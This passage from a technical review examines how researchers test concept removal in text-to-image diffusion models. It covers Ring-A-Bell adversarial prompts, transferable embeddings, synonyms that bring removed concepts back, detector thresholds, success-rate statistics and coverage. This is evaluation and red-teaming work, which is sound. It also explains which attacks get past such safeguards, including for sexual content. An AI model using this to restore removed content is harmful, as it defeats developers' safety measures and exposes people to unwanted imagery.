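| Text encoder | Safe-CLIP | 65.42 |
| Text encoder | AdvUnlearn | 0.93 |
| Text encoder | DES | 0.93 |
| Text encoder | TEA | 0.00 |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 107 prompts, so 0.93% is one image. AdvUnlearn, a method from 2024, trains the encoder on prompts that an attack has optimised against it. This takes about 15 hours, compared with about 5 seconds for TEA. AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA all have low rates, as expected from the argument.

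Changing the encoder does not always stop such prompts, though. Safe-CLIP also fine-tunes the encoder, and nearly two thirds of the prompts still worked. GLoCE and SalUn, meanwhile, had low rates with the original encoder. A tester who sees a rate near zero therefore can't tell from the rate alone whether the encoder is responsible. For an open model, comparing the encoder's weights with the published ones would show whether the developer has changed it.

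Farashah and colleagues tried a weaker version of TEA that aligned only the encodings of the words expressing the concept. Attention inside the encoder spreads information about the concept to the positions of other words, and the weaker version left it there. The success rate of prompts from MMA-Diffusion rose from 1.20% with the full method to 28.30% with the weaker version. Testing with only the Ring-A-Bell prompts would have missed this difference, because their success rate was 0.00% with both versions.

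Farashah and colleagues also tested Ring-A-Bell with full access to models modified to remove ten celebrities. The success rate was 0.8% for TEA and 0.0% for AdvUnlearn, compared with 8.4% for UCE and 16.0% for ESD. An outdated copy of the encoder is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason prepared prompts fail on models modified with TEA or AdvUnlearn.

### Models with other encoders, or several

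Stable Diffusion 1.4 has one text encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. Stable Diffusion XL has two CLIP encoders. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large has two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL, the encoder of a large language model. FLUX.1-dev uses CLIP to produce a summary vector for the whole prompt and T5-XXL to produce vectors for the individual tokens.

Switching between versions of CLIP may do little harm. Hsu and colleagues report that models using different versions produced similar images from the same prompts in one of their comparisons, but they give only sample images, not measurements. They tried Stable Diffusion XL only through an online service, and that test doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

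T5 differs more because every token exchanges information with every other, whereas in CLIP's text encoder each token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens, so context accumulates towards the end of the prompt. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uni-AdaVD*, tested which tokens carry the information about a concept by setting some tokens' value vectors to zero. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the content words removed the cartoon dog Snoopy, but zeroing the tokens that mark the end of the text was more effective for sexual content. In FLUX, which uses T5, neither worked reliably.

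A prompt whose CLIP encoding is close to the goal may have a T5 encoding that is far from the corresponding point for T5. The two encoders also split text into tokens differently, which matters more for strings of word fragments than for ordinary sentences. A tester can repeat the preparation with T5, but this requires a second search and produces a second set of prompts.

Ring-A-Bell prompts do have some effect on these models. Farashah and colleagues report success rates of 37.97% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 72.15% on FLUX.1-dev, both unmodified, compared with 98.13% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The encoder may not be the cause of the drop, because the models also differ in their training data and denoisers. The prompt sets differ too, since the newer models' percentages are consistent with a set of 79 prompts. Some of the success could come from readable words in the prompts that point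 to the concept, which any encoder would recognise.

The detector also adds uncertainty. Farashah and colleagues inspected images from FLUX that the detector had counted as successes after removal, and found clothed people. With a second classifier, LlavaGuard, the rate on the unmodified FLUX was 46.84% instead of 72.15%.

Such rates on unmodified models limit what a test can show. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a rate of 37.97% means that 30 of 79 prompts produced the concept. The other 49 didn't produce it before removal, so a tester learns almost nothing from their failure afterwards. TEA reduced the rate to 6.33%, or 5 prompts, which should be compared with the 30 that worked before removal.

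Developers can also benefit from shared encoders. Farashah and colleagues took the CLIP and T5 encoders they had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and loaded them into FLUX without further training. The success rate of the Ring-A-Bell prompts fell from 72.15% to 48.10% when measured with the first detector, and from 46.84% to 16.46% when measured with LlavaGuard.

### Removal that reaches beyond the concept's name

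Even with the right encoder, a prepared prompt fails if the removal affects the whole region of encodings around the concept. Suppose the denoiser mostly uses the first number in the two-number encodings to draw cars. A removal that affects only encodings very close to that of the word "car" would not affect a candidate at (4, 2), but one that makes the denoiser ignore the first number would defeat any prompt that works by raising it, including those built with the concept vector (2, 0.5). This broader removal would probably damage buses and vans as well, because their encodings are likely to depend on the same number.

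SalUn, which changes the weights that matter most for the target concept, may be an example of such broad removal. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from a reference set, and lower is better. On ordinary captions, SalUn's FID was 36.44, compared with 11.96 for ESD and 13.96 for TEA. GLoCE had a low success rate without this damage to ordinary images, with an FID of 13.98. It adds small modules to the denoiser that act only when features of the forming image activate them. In principle, such a module can respond to a car taking shape in the image, whatever the wording of the prompt.

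In *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked why learned embeddings, which are input vectors that stand in for a word, often fail on models other than the one they were learned on. They learned embeddings for one removed concept, Barack Obama, on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on versions modified by UCE, ESD, Forget-Me-Not and Concept Ablation. In a scatter plot, the embeddings mostly clustered by model, and only those from the original model and the Concept Ablation version overlapped considerably.

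Han and colleagues suggest that gradient descent tends to find an embedding close to the concept's name and get stuck there, because the name already works well on the original model. Most removal methods target the name, so they affect nearby embeddings first. An embedding further from the name that still evokes the concept is more likely to still work after removal. To find such embeddings, they propose alternating between learning an embedding that evokes the concept on the original model and fine-tuning that model until the embedding stops working.

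The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Without the alternation, embeddings from the original model brought Obama back after Concept Ablation but mostly failed on the other modified models, as expected from the clusters. With the alternation, recognition of Obama on those other models rose during the search. But the plot covers only one concept, and it doesn't show how far from the name a removal method's effect extends.

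On the original model, the transferable embedding reproduces an artist's style less reliably than the artist's name does. A classifier recognised Monet's style in every image made with his name, but in only 50% of those made with the embedding. On the four modified models, it recognised his style in 9% to 29% of the images made with the embedding. For Marc Chagall, the drop on the original model was smaller, from 99.5% to 89.0%, and the embedding's rate on the modified models was 49.0% to 86.0%.

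Han and colleagues compared their embeddings with Ring-A-Bell prompts and with embeddings they learned directly on a modified model using Pham and colleagues' method. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four removal methods.

| Removed concept | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Learned on Forget-Me-Not | Learned on Concept Ablation | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
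| Dog | 23.3 | 54.0 | 87.8 | 83.0 | 94.5 |
| English springer (a dog breed) | 17.8 | 4.3 | 27.8 | 32.5 | 42.8 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.0 | 1.3 | 30.3 | 18.5 | 45.3 |
| Sexual content | 17.2 | 36.2 | 31.5 | 53.4 | 64.9 |
| Barack Obama | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 12.8 | 55.5 |

The average for each of the two learned embeddings includes its result on the model it was learned on. For Van Gogh's style, the embedding learned on the Concept Ablation model succeeded 44% of the time on that model, 26% on UCE, 3% on ESD and 1% on Forget-Me-Not. The embedding learned on the Forget-Me-Not model succeeded 60% of the time on Concept Ablation, 9% on ESD and 1% on UCE.

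Ring-A-Bell's prepared prompts did better on dogs than their average suggests. Forget-Me-Not had barely removed dogs, so ordinary prompts succeeded 65% of the time and Ring-A-Bell's 66%. On the other three models, Ring-A-Bell raised the average success rate from 9.3% to 50.0%, and the same prompts worked on all three. They achieved almost nothing for the springer, Van Gogh and Obama. On Forget-Me-Not, they produced a springer 16% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary prompts.

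Han and colleagues' explanation could account for this pattern. If every pair for Van Gogh differs only by "with Van Gogh style", the concept vector contains little except what his name adds, and the goal may lie in the region that the removal affected. "Dog" has many related words and contexts, so removing the word may leave more of its neighbourhood intact. Han and colleagues also suggest a simpler reason: a few discrete tokens can't describe a particular face or breed precisely enough. Results from UnlearnDiff, a white-box test that searches for prompts, support this second reason. Its search had a 0% success rate for Van Gogh, Obama and the springer even though Han and colleagues ran it on the ESD model itself, so transfer between models can't have been the only obstacle.

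The comparison also does not show whether Ring-A-Bell's prompts were effective. Han and colleagues used 16 tokens and a strength of 3 throughout, while Hsu and colleagues had used 38 tokens and a strength of 0.9 to bring back Van Gogh's style. The higher strength puts the goal far from where it was in the earlier demonstration. The main comparison has no results for the unmodified model, which would show whether the prompts could produce the style at all.

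The embeddings that transferred best cannot replace prepared prompts in many tests, because finding them requires the original diffusion model and pictures of the concept, and using them requires a way to feed vectors into the model under test. But results with these embeddings show that a concept has not necessarily been removed just because prepared prompts fail to produce it, so such a failure is weak evidence of removal. After ESD, Ring-A-Bell had a success rate of 0% for Van Gogh's style, while Han and colleagues' embedding had 34%.

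### What "model-agnostic" can mean

Hsu and colleagues call Ring-A-Bell "model-agnostic" and say that a tester can prepare the whole evaluation "without prior knowledge of the target model". The method needs a text encoder, which they describe as CLIP's or a general one. But when they explain the method in detail, they say it requires no knowledge of the model "except for the access of the text encoder".

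Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) object in *Erased but Exploitable* that Ring-A-Bell and QF-Attack need information about the target model's text encoder, which may be unavailable for a deployed model. Their method, BEAP, uses a separately obtained encoder. Much like Ring-A-Bell, it computes an average difference between paired prompts, which it uses to list related words for a language model that writes the test prompts. Unlike Ring-A-Bell, BEAP then revises the prompts in response to the images, which can correct for a mismatch between its encoder and the target model's.

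Their experiments don't settle the disagreement because they all use Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose encoder is public. A direct test would be to prepare prompts for the same concept with several encoders, run every set on models with each of those encoders, and compare success rates when the model's encoder matches the one used to prepare the prompts and when it doesn't.

Other papers use "model-agnostic" more loosely. *ART* (2024) presents a method in which language and vision models write prompts, look at the resulting images and revise the prompts round by round. The paper classes this method as model-agnostic because it needs no gradients from the image model and no prior knowledge of it, although it depends on the model's images throughout. In the same comparison, *ART* does not class MMA-Diffusion as model-agnostic because that method needs gradients, directly or indirectly, from the image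 model.

Preparing prompts with Ring-A-Bell doesn't depend on the denoiser or the removal method, provided the tested model uses the text encoder they were prepared with. This covers a large family of models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but not every text-to-image model.

A tester can run the prompts without knowing which encoder a model uses. If a model that supposedly cannot draw cars produces a car, the removal was incomplete, whichever encoder was used to write the prompt. A result with no car is harder to interpret, because either a mismatched encoder or a thorough removal could explain it.

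### What preparation costs

Let P be the number of prompts, M the number of models, a the cost of preparing one prompt and g the cost of generating one image. Let b be the cost of finding one prompt for a particular model. If each final prompt produces one image per model, the two approaches cost

prepared prompts: P·a + M·P·g

model-specific prompts: M·P·(b + g)

Preparing prompts in advance takes less time than searching for prompts for each model when the number of models, M, is greater than a/b, where a is the time to prepare a prompt and b is the time for a model-specific search. The number of prompts, P, doesn't affect this comparison, and generating the images takes the same time either way. If preparing a prompt takes 10 minutes and a model-specific search takes 4, preparation saves time when there are at least three models. M counts only models for which the prompts are suitable,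 which usually means models with the same encoder and the same target concept.

Preparing prompts with Ring-A-Bell's genetic algorithm takes substantial computation. With 200 candidates over 3,000 generations, the search needs up to about 600,000 text encodings per prompt, or up to about 57 million for 95 starting prompts. Computing a concept vector from 50 pairs of prompts adds only 100 encodings. Hsu and colleagues also report results that count a starting prompt as successful if any of three prepared versions works, which triples the preparation and the number of images. They give the search settings but no running time.

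Suppose, for illustration, that one pass through the denoiser takes as much compute as 50 text encodings, though the true ratio depends on the model and hardware. With 50 denoising steps and two predictions per step, an image takes 100 passes, which is equivalent to 5,000 encodings. Preparing one prompt then takes as much compute as generating up to 120 images.

Query-based tests use most of their computing to generate images, so b is roughly the number of images they need. Hsu and colleagues ran one such method, SneakyPrompt, with its default limit of 60 queries per prompt. At that limit, preparing prompts in advance would break even at two models. BEAP averaged 32.1 images per prompt, so preparation would take less computing than BEAP from the fourth model onwards. These results are sensitive to how much computing a denoiser pass is assumed to take relative to an encoding. If a pass took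 as much as 200 encodings, preparing a prompt would take only as much computing as 30 images, slightly less than BEAP's average for a single model.

A white-box search uses its computing on optimisation steps. In one common design, each step compares the noise predictions of the original and modified models, then works backwards through the modified one to find the gradient. If the backward calculation takes about as much computing as two passes, a step takes four passes, or 200 encodings at the first ratio. Preparing the prompts would then take as much computing as 3,000 steps. A search that needed only 1,000 steps per model would use less computing than preparation for one or two models, the same amount for three, and more for four or more.

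The choice of search can matter more than the number of models. A gradient search on the text encoder, such as PEZ, might take 3,000 steps, each needing about as much computation as three encodings for its forward and backward calculations. The total is equivalent to 9,000 encodings, which is less computation than generating two images. But in Hsu and colleagues' tests on ESD, PEZ did no better than the starting prompts for sexual content, so using it would have saved computation without producing a useful result.

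If prepared and model-specific prompts succeed at different rates, the comparison should use images per success. When a share s of prompts succeeds, this is (a/M + g)/s for prepared prompts and (b + g)/s for model-specific ones, each with its own s. Suppose a = 120, b = 32 and g = 1, all measured in images, with M = 10 models. If 20% of prepared prompts and 60% of model-specific prompts succeed, prepared prompts take 65 images per success and model-specific ones take 55, although a prepared prompt takes only 13 images and a model-specific one takes 33. With 20 models, prepared prompts take 35 images per success.

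TEA's evaluation gives an idea of how large M can become. The main comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4 covers 12 models, including the unmodified one. Farashah and colleagues ran the same Ring-A-Bell prompts on seven more variants of TEA to study its settings. Running the 107 prompts on all 19 models takes 2,033 images. A new prompt search for each model would have taken about 65,000 images at BEAP's average. Preparing the set with the genetic algorithm would have added the equivalent of up to 12,840 images to the 2,033, but they avoided this step by using a published set.

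The number of models to test grows most easily during development. UCE takes about 2 seconds to edit a model and TEA about 5 seconds to train, so a developer can make dozens of versions in an afternoon. Finding new prompts for each version would take far longer than making it. A fixed set also gives every version the same inputs, so a difference between two versions' results doesn't come from finding better prompts for one of them.

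For a tester who has one model's weights, preparing prompts may well take more work than a white-box test, and it uses less information. Preparation helps when the tester cannot get the weights, because a company can run the prepared set on its own machines and return only the images or the detector's results. The company doesn't have to give an outsider its weights or answer a long series of requests. Komaei Koma and colleagues note that BEAP's evaluation doesn't cover deployments that allow far fewer queries, delay their responses or withhold the images. A prepared set needs only one run per prompt and still works if responses are delayed, and a company that withholds the images can run the detector itself.

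## How success and coverage are measured

The success rate can be a share of images or a share of prompts. Hsu and colleagues define it as

success rate = images that contain the removed concept ÷ all images

*EGLOCE* (2026), which introduces a way of steering the model during generation, defines the success rate as a share of prompts rather than images. The two measures are equal with one image per prompt but can differ with several. Suppose 10 prompts for cars produce 4 images each, and 8 of the 40 images show a car. The success rate by images is 20%. If one image of a car is enough for a prompt to count, the rate by prompts is 20% when two prompts produced all eight car images, but 80% when eight prompts produced one each.

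### Detectors and thresholds

The usual detector for sexual content is NudeNet, which locates body parts in an image and gives each one a label and a confidence score. Testers have to choose which labels to count and what score threshold to use. Hsu and colleagues count four labels. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine, including armpits, feet and bellies, at a threshold of 0.6. *GEM* (2026) also uses 0.6, while *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses 0.45. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8, because NudeNet raises many false alarms at lower thresholds.

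The choice of labels can reverse a result. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports NudeNet's counts for each label on images generated from I2P prompts by a model that builds pictures at successively finer scales. Across all nine labels, detections fell from 1,042 in the unmodified model's images to 646 after UCE, which seems to have removed more than a third of the content. But 485 of the original detections were armpits. Detections for the four labels that Hsu and colleagues use rose from 286 to 326, so by that measure UCE seems to have removed nothing.

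Hsu and colleagues saw a large effect too when they scored prompts from P4D, a white-box test, in two ways. P4D's own rule uses NudeNet to classify the whole image as safe or unsafe, with a threshold of 0.45. On ESD, the prompts had a success rate of 66.31% by this rule and 21.05% by the four-label rule. (These figures follow the paper's text, since its table has the two rules the other way round.)

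For violence, Hsu and colleagues use Q16, a classifier built on CLIP that judges whether an image is inappropriate. Any image that Q16 flags, whatever the reason, therefore counts as a success for violence.

Objects are easier to check for when an ordinary image classifier has a class for them. "Robust Concept Erasure" counts a church or a parachute as present if it is the classifier's top prediction, and for some other objects it asks a vision-language model a yes/no question. Another option is GroundingDINO, which takes a phrase such as "golf ball" and returns boxes around the matching parts of the image. Each box has a score, so the tester again needs a threshold.

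Tests that use a style classifier must also set how high a style has to rank to count as present. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, count an image as a Van Gogh only if his style is the top prediction among 129. "Robust Concept Erasure" accepts a style anywhere in the top ten. A classifier that ranked 129 styles at random would put Van Gogh in the top ten for about 8% of images.

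### Detector errors

Suppose a detector recognises a share s of the images that contain a car and raises a false alarm on a share f of those that don't. If the true success rate is p, the tester will on average observe

observed rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a true rate of 40% appears as 39%, because missed cars and false alarms nearly cancel. A true rate of zero appears as 5%. False alarms therefore matter most when removal has worked well. To solve the equation for p, a tester has to measure s and f on images like those in the test.

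Xiang and colleagues found false alarms from an automatic celebrity detector after removing Taylor Swift's likeness from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three sets of attack prompts, one made with Ring-A-Bell, had success rates of 4% to 8% according to the detector. The researchers looked at all eight images behind these figures and recognised her in none of them.

Detectors also miss some of the content they are meant to flag. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) audited a nudity detector and found a miss rate of 11.94% even on simple generated images. The training data may be one cause. *UnsafeBench* (2024) reports that classifiers trained only on real-world images, as NudeNet was, are less effective on AI-generated ones. The miss rate can also depend on the concept. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), image classifiers caught 99.5% of the sexual images that people had marked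 as unsafe but only 58.8% of the violent ones. If a model has a lower success rate for violence than for sexual content, the detectors may account for some of the difference.

Two detectors can give very different success rates for the same images. Farashah and colleagues scored images that the unmodified FLUX.1-dev had made from MMA-Diffusion prompts. NudeNet counted 67.90% as successes and LlavaGuard 11.50%. They suggest that FLUX's higher resolution and more realistic skin make a body-part detector such as NudeNet more likely to respond. They kept NudeNet for their main experiments to keep their results comparable with earlier work. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses a multimodal language model as its main judge and also reports NudeNet's rates.

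Reporting results from two detectors shows where they disagree, but someone has to look at the images to determine which is right. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) describes a manageable way to do this. Two people independently labelled 400 randomly chosen images as safe or unsafe and resolved their differences by discussion. Three automatic checkers agreed with these labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images, and the authors used the best one for the rest of their study.

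A low detection rate can be misleading even when the detector is perfect, because a model that returns only grey blurs would score 0% for cars. "Example-Based Spatial Guidance" notes that a low rate alone does not show that the image still fits the prompt, which is one reason researchers also measure image quality.

### Seeds and numbers of images

The seed determines the random noise from which an image starts. The same prompt may produce an empty street with one seed and a car with another. Hsu and colleagues fix the seed, which makes a run repeatable. If a tester uses the same seeds on every model, the models' results don't differ because some started with luckier noise. But if someone tries five seeds and reports the one with the most cars, the published rate is the best of five attempts, though it looks like the result of one.

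More images per prompt give a better idea of how reliably each prompt works, but they are a poor substitute for more prompts. If each of 95 prompts either always brings back the concept or never does, 950 images, ten from each prompt, would contain no more information about the success rate than 95 images, one from each.

### How much 34 successes in 95 can show

Hsu and colleagues' success rate of 35.79% for sexual content on ESD means that 34 of 95 prompts worked. The usual approximation for the uncertainty is

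standard error = √(0.358 × 0.642 / 95) = 0.049

95% interval = 0.358 ± 1.96 × 0.049, or about 26% to 45%

The true rate could plausibly be up to roughly 10 points higher or lower than the published one, so the second decimal place is meaningless. A tester would need four times as many prompts to halve that margin.

This formula fails when no prompt succeeds, because it then gives an interval of zero width. A direct calculation gives a usable upper limit. If the true success rate is p, the chance that all 95 prompts fail is (1 − p)⁹⁵, which drops to 5% when p is 3.1%. Zero successes in 95 prompts are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 50 with a rate of up to about 6%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites warnings from earlier work on language models that small evaluations lead to wide intervals and unreliable comparisons.

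The interval covers only sampling error, as if the 95 prompts were a random sample of all the prompts that someone could prepare in the same way. It doesn't include the detector's errors. It also treats the prompts as independent, although Hsu and colleagues made all of them with the same concept vector. If that vector was unusually good or bad, it affected all 95 prompts. A tester can find out how much this matters by computing the vector again from new pairs and repeating the search.

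When two models receive the same prompts, comparing the results prompt by prompt can be more informative than comparing two separate intervals. Suppose 34 prompts bring back cars in model A and 26 do in model B, and the intervals overlap considerably. If the 26 are all among the 34, eight prompts worked only on A and none only on B, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If 20 prompts worked only on A and 12 only on B, the totals are the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Readers can make this calculation only if the tester publishes the result for each prompt.

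### One attempt and the best of three

Hsu and colleagues calculate union scores, counting a starting prompt as a success if any of its three prepared versions worked. The versions differ in length or strength. For sexual content on ESD, the union score was 55.79% (53 of 95 starting prompts), compared with 35.79% for the single configuration.

Extra attempts raise such a score even when the prompts are no better. If three independent attempts each had a success rate of 35.79%, the chance of at least one success would be

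1 − (1 − 0.3579)³ = 0.735

or about 74%. The union's 55.79% is well below this figure, and there are two possible reasons. The other two configurations may have worked less often. Both used 77 tokens, at strengths of 2 and 2.5, and the nearest setting with a published score, 77 tokens at a strength of 3, had a success rate of 20.00%. With one attempt at 35.79% and two at 20%, independence would give 59%, close to the actual result.

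The attempts may also not have been independent, since all three prompts came from the same starting prompt. In the extreme case, the same 34 starting prompts would succeed every time, and the best-of-three score would still be 35.79%. Converting between single-attempt and best-of-three scores therefore requires knowing how the successes overlap.

Comparing the union's 55.79% with the unaltered starting prompts' 12.63% exaggerates the benefit of preparing prompts, because each starting prompt had only one attempt. If each had been used to generate three independent images, each with a 12.63% chance of success, about 33% of the starting prompts would have succeeded at least once. A fair comparison would give both kinds of prompt either one attempt or three.

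In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for attacks on language models. They treat a success rate as an estimate of some underlying quantity and argue that two rates are comparable only if their underlying quantities are. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. A larger trial would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. They add that a valid comparison also depends on the judge (in image tests, the detector), which is often a very imperfect stand-in for whether the attack really succeeded.

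### Two controls

A success rate on a modified model is hard to interpret without two other results. Running the unmodified model on the same prompts shows whether they can produce the concept at all. Running the modified model on plain prompts that name the concept shows whether prepared prompts were needed to bring it back.

Xiang and colleagues report both for Van Gogh's style. The table gives some of their success rates in percent. Most are multiples of 2, which would be consistent with 50 images per rate.

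| Model | Plain prompts | Ring-A-Bell prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 76 | 90 |
| SPM | 42 | 48 |
| RECE | 18 | 20 |
| Concept Ablation | 12 | 14 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10 | 6 |
| ESD | 2 | 6 |
| STEREO | 0 | 0 |

The prepared prompts succeeded 48% of the time on SPM, but simply asking for a Van Gogh worked almost as often, so prepared prompts were not needed to reveal this weakness. Their 90% success rate on the unmodified model shows that they can produce the style, which makes their low rate on ESD more informative. Han and colleagues' main comparison lacked this control. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, the prepared prompts worked but added at most 6 points, or three images, to the rates for plain prompts on modified models.

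For Taylor Swift, the plain prompts succeeded more often than the Ring-A-Bell prompts. Their success rate was 100% on the unmodified model and 38% on ESD, compared with 56% and 12% for Ring-A-Bell. Testing with only the Ring-A-Bell prompts would have underestimated how much of her likeness ESD had left in the model.

In Hsu and colleagues' study, 89 of the 95 prepared prompts worked on the unmodified model. If the 34 that worked on ESD were all among those 89, then 38% of the working prompts still worked after the removal. Comparing the prepared prompts with their starting prompts shows what the preparation added, but a starting prompt may not name the concept, so it can't replace a plain prompt that does.

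### What coverage means

A hundred prompts that all bring back red sports cars have a success rate of 100%, but they provide no information about buses. Coverage is how much of the range of ways in which a concept can return a prompt set tests. This range has at least four dimensions:

- Subtypes: if the target concept is "vehicle", the set should test for cars, buses, bicycles and tractors.
- Wordings: prompts can name the concept, use a synonym, describe it without naming it, or hint at it through the scene.
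- Starting prompts: a car can return in a rainy street, in a museum or as a toy on a table.
- Models: the same prompts may succeed after one removal method and fail after another, or fail on a model with a different text encoder.

According to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), early evaluations often used only a few direct prompts, while newer ones increasingly test paraphrases and other names, combinations of concepts, and changes of style or context.

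Starting prompts usually get too little attention. Hsu and colleagues' starting prompts for sexual content often already produced it, so we can learn little from their results about prepared prompts that begin with a scene unrelated to the concept.

### Subtypes that survive

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested subtypes on a large scale in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They sorted 79 everyday objects into 11 categories, such as vehicles, food and furniture. For each object they wrote 64 prompts, using its name alone and with every combination of up to three attributes (size, colour and material, with three options for each), as in "small red wooden car". This gave 5,056 prompts and, at four images per prompt, 20,224 images for each model.

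They then used each of six methods to remove a whole category by name, and prompted the model for members of that category. After removing "vehicle", for example, they prompted it for a car and a red car. CLIP classified each image into one of the categories, and the table gives the percentage of images it still assigned to the removed category.

| Removed category | Unmodified model | ESD | UCE | MACE |
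|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 91.6 |
| Food | 94.3 | 90.1 | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| Furniture | 97.0 | 90.6 | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Kitchen | 94.5 | 66.1 | 63.1 | 58.9 |
| Indoor | 86.0 | 62.2 | 61.6 | 57.4 |

In seven of the eleven categories, the rate stayed above 80% with all six methods. (The number of categories is given as six in one place in the paper's text and eight in another.) For vehicles, removal barely changed the rate, even though the sample images show that the methods had suppressed the category word itself.

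Whether this is a failure depends on what the developer set out to remove. If the model still draws bicycles, a developer who wanted it to draw no vehicles has failed, but one who only wanted to break the link with the word "vehicle" has succeeded. A test report should therefore list the subtypes that belong to the target concept. CLIP's classifications also call for some caution, because it had to assign every image to a category. A street scene without a car might still match "vehicle" better than "food".

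Removal of a single object was also incomplete. Across an object's name and all its variants, Saha and colleagues found that CLIP still detected the object in 23% to 34% of images on average, compared with 93% for the unmodified model. All the methods could suppress "a bird" but still draw a red bird. The object appeared more often the further a prompt was from the bare name.

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) may help explain this pattern. It measured how removing a single concept affected many others. Only closely related concepts changed much, and removing concept A affected concept B differently than removing B affected A. If removal affects only closely related concepts, a broad word such as "vehicle" may be too far from "bicycle" for removing one to affect the other.

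The 5,056 prompts cover subtypes and their attributes thoroughly, but every one names the object, so none describes a car indirectly. A small set of prepared prompts could cover wordings that this much larger set misses.

### Synonyms and translations

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, a benchmark that tests slightly more indirect wording. It has more than 100 concepts, each with over 10 prompts of varying length and detail, and uses 10 images per prompt. People checked the concepts beforehand and dropped those that existing models struggled to draw, so the selection provides part of the control on the unmodified model.

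Amara and colleagues mainly measure damage to concepts that should remain. They test four kinds of related concepts: objects that look alike, artists with similar styles, a group and its members, and pairs that people often mention together, such as sun and moon. For each removed concept, they report three rates. Efficacy is how often CLIP still recognises the concept in images generated from its name, and generality is how often it does so for synonyms and paraphrases, so both should be low. Sensitivity is how often CLIP recognises similar concepts that the developer wanted to keep, so it should be high. If someone removes "cat", "kitten" and "tabby" test generality, while "tiger" and "cheetah" test sensitivity.

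The table gives the average percentages for ten objects. Receler, like AdvUnlearn, trains against adversarial prompts.

| Method | Removed name (efficacy) | Synonyms (generality) | Similar concepts to keep (sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

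With every removal method, synonyms brought the object back much more often than its name did. The rate with synonyms was roughly twice as high after ESD and more than four times as high after AdvUnlearn. A thesaurus would have been enough to find these failures without a search, which is a reason to test ordinary synonyms as well as prepared prompts.

The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) tests removal in other languages by having a language model translate 1,000 prompts for each concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. A model that no longer generates a golf ball when prompted in English may still generate one from the Spanish *pelota de golf*.

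Results are most useful when testers keep those for different kinds of prompt separate. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) propose a score that converts the success rate and FID, a measure of image quality, to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes their harmonic mean. At an FID of 14, cutting the success rate from 50% to zero raises the score only from 0.35 to 0.42 (using natural logarithms). The score can help rank methods, but it can't show whether a concept came back through synonyms, subtypes or prepared prompts.

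### When a broader concept vector has a lower success rate

Greater coverage can lower the success rate. Hsu and colleagues tested how the number of prompt pairs affected their results for violence. The sets of 10 and 20 pairs were about blood, and the set of 30 also included firearms and robbery. The table gives the success rates in percent, each based on 250 prompts.

| Model | 10 pairs | 20 pairs | 30 pairs |
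|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 97.6 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| ESD | 57.2 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 80.0 | 87.6 | 76.4 |
| Negative prompts | 80.8 | 89.2 | 80.0 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 78.4 | 80.0 | 79.6 |

On ESD, adding the new subjects reduced the rate from 66% to 54%, or from 165 images to 135. Hsu and colleagues attribute the drop to the detector, Q16, which recognises blood easily. If so, the broader prompts may have produced images of violence that Q16 didn't flag, and the test would have scored lower despite covering more of the concept.

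The detector explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Going from 10 to 20 pairs raised the rate on ESD by 8.8 points with no change of subject, so part of the later drop could be variation between concept vectors. Averaging over more varied pairs may also produce a shorter vector, in which case the same strength would move the prompts less far towards the concept. People could test the detector explanation by labelling a sample of images from both sets and checking whether Q16 missed more in the broader one.

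A tester who tunes prompts only for a high success rate may end up with a narrow set. For vehicles, the easiest way to raise the score would be to keep only the subtypes that the detector recognises best.

### A possible measure of coverage

One way to put a number on coverage is to pool the failures that all available tests have found and calculate

coverage = known failures that the prompt set finds ÷ all known failures

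Suppose a developer has removed "vehicle" from a model, and testers count each combination of subtype and kind of wording as one possible failure. They test the model with a list of subtype names, a set of descriptions written by hand and a set of prepared prompts. The table shows which failures each test found.

| Wording | Car | Bus | Bicycle | Tractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtype named | none | list of names | list of names | list of names |
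| Described without its name | descriptions | none | descriptions | descriptions |
| Unreadable string | prepared prompts | prepared prompts | none | none |

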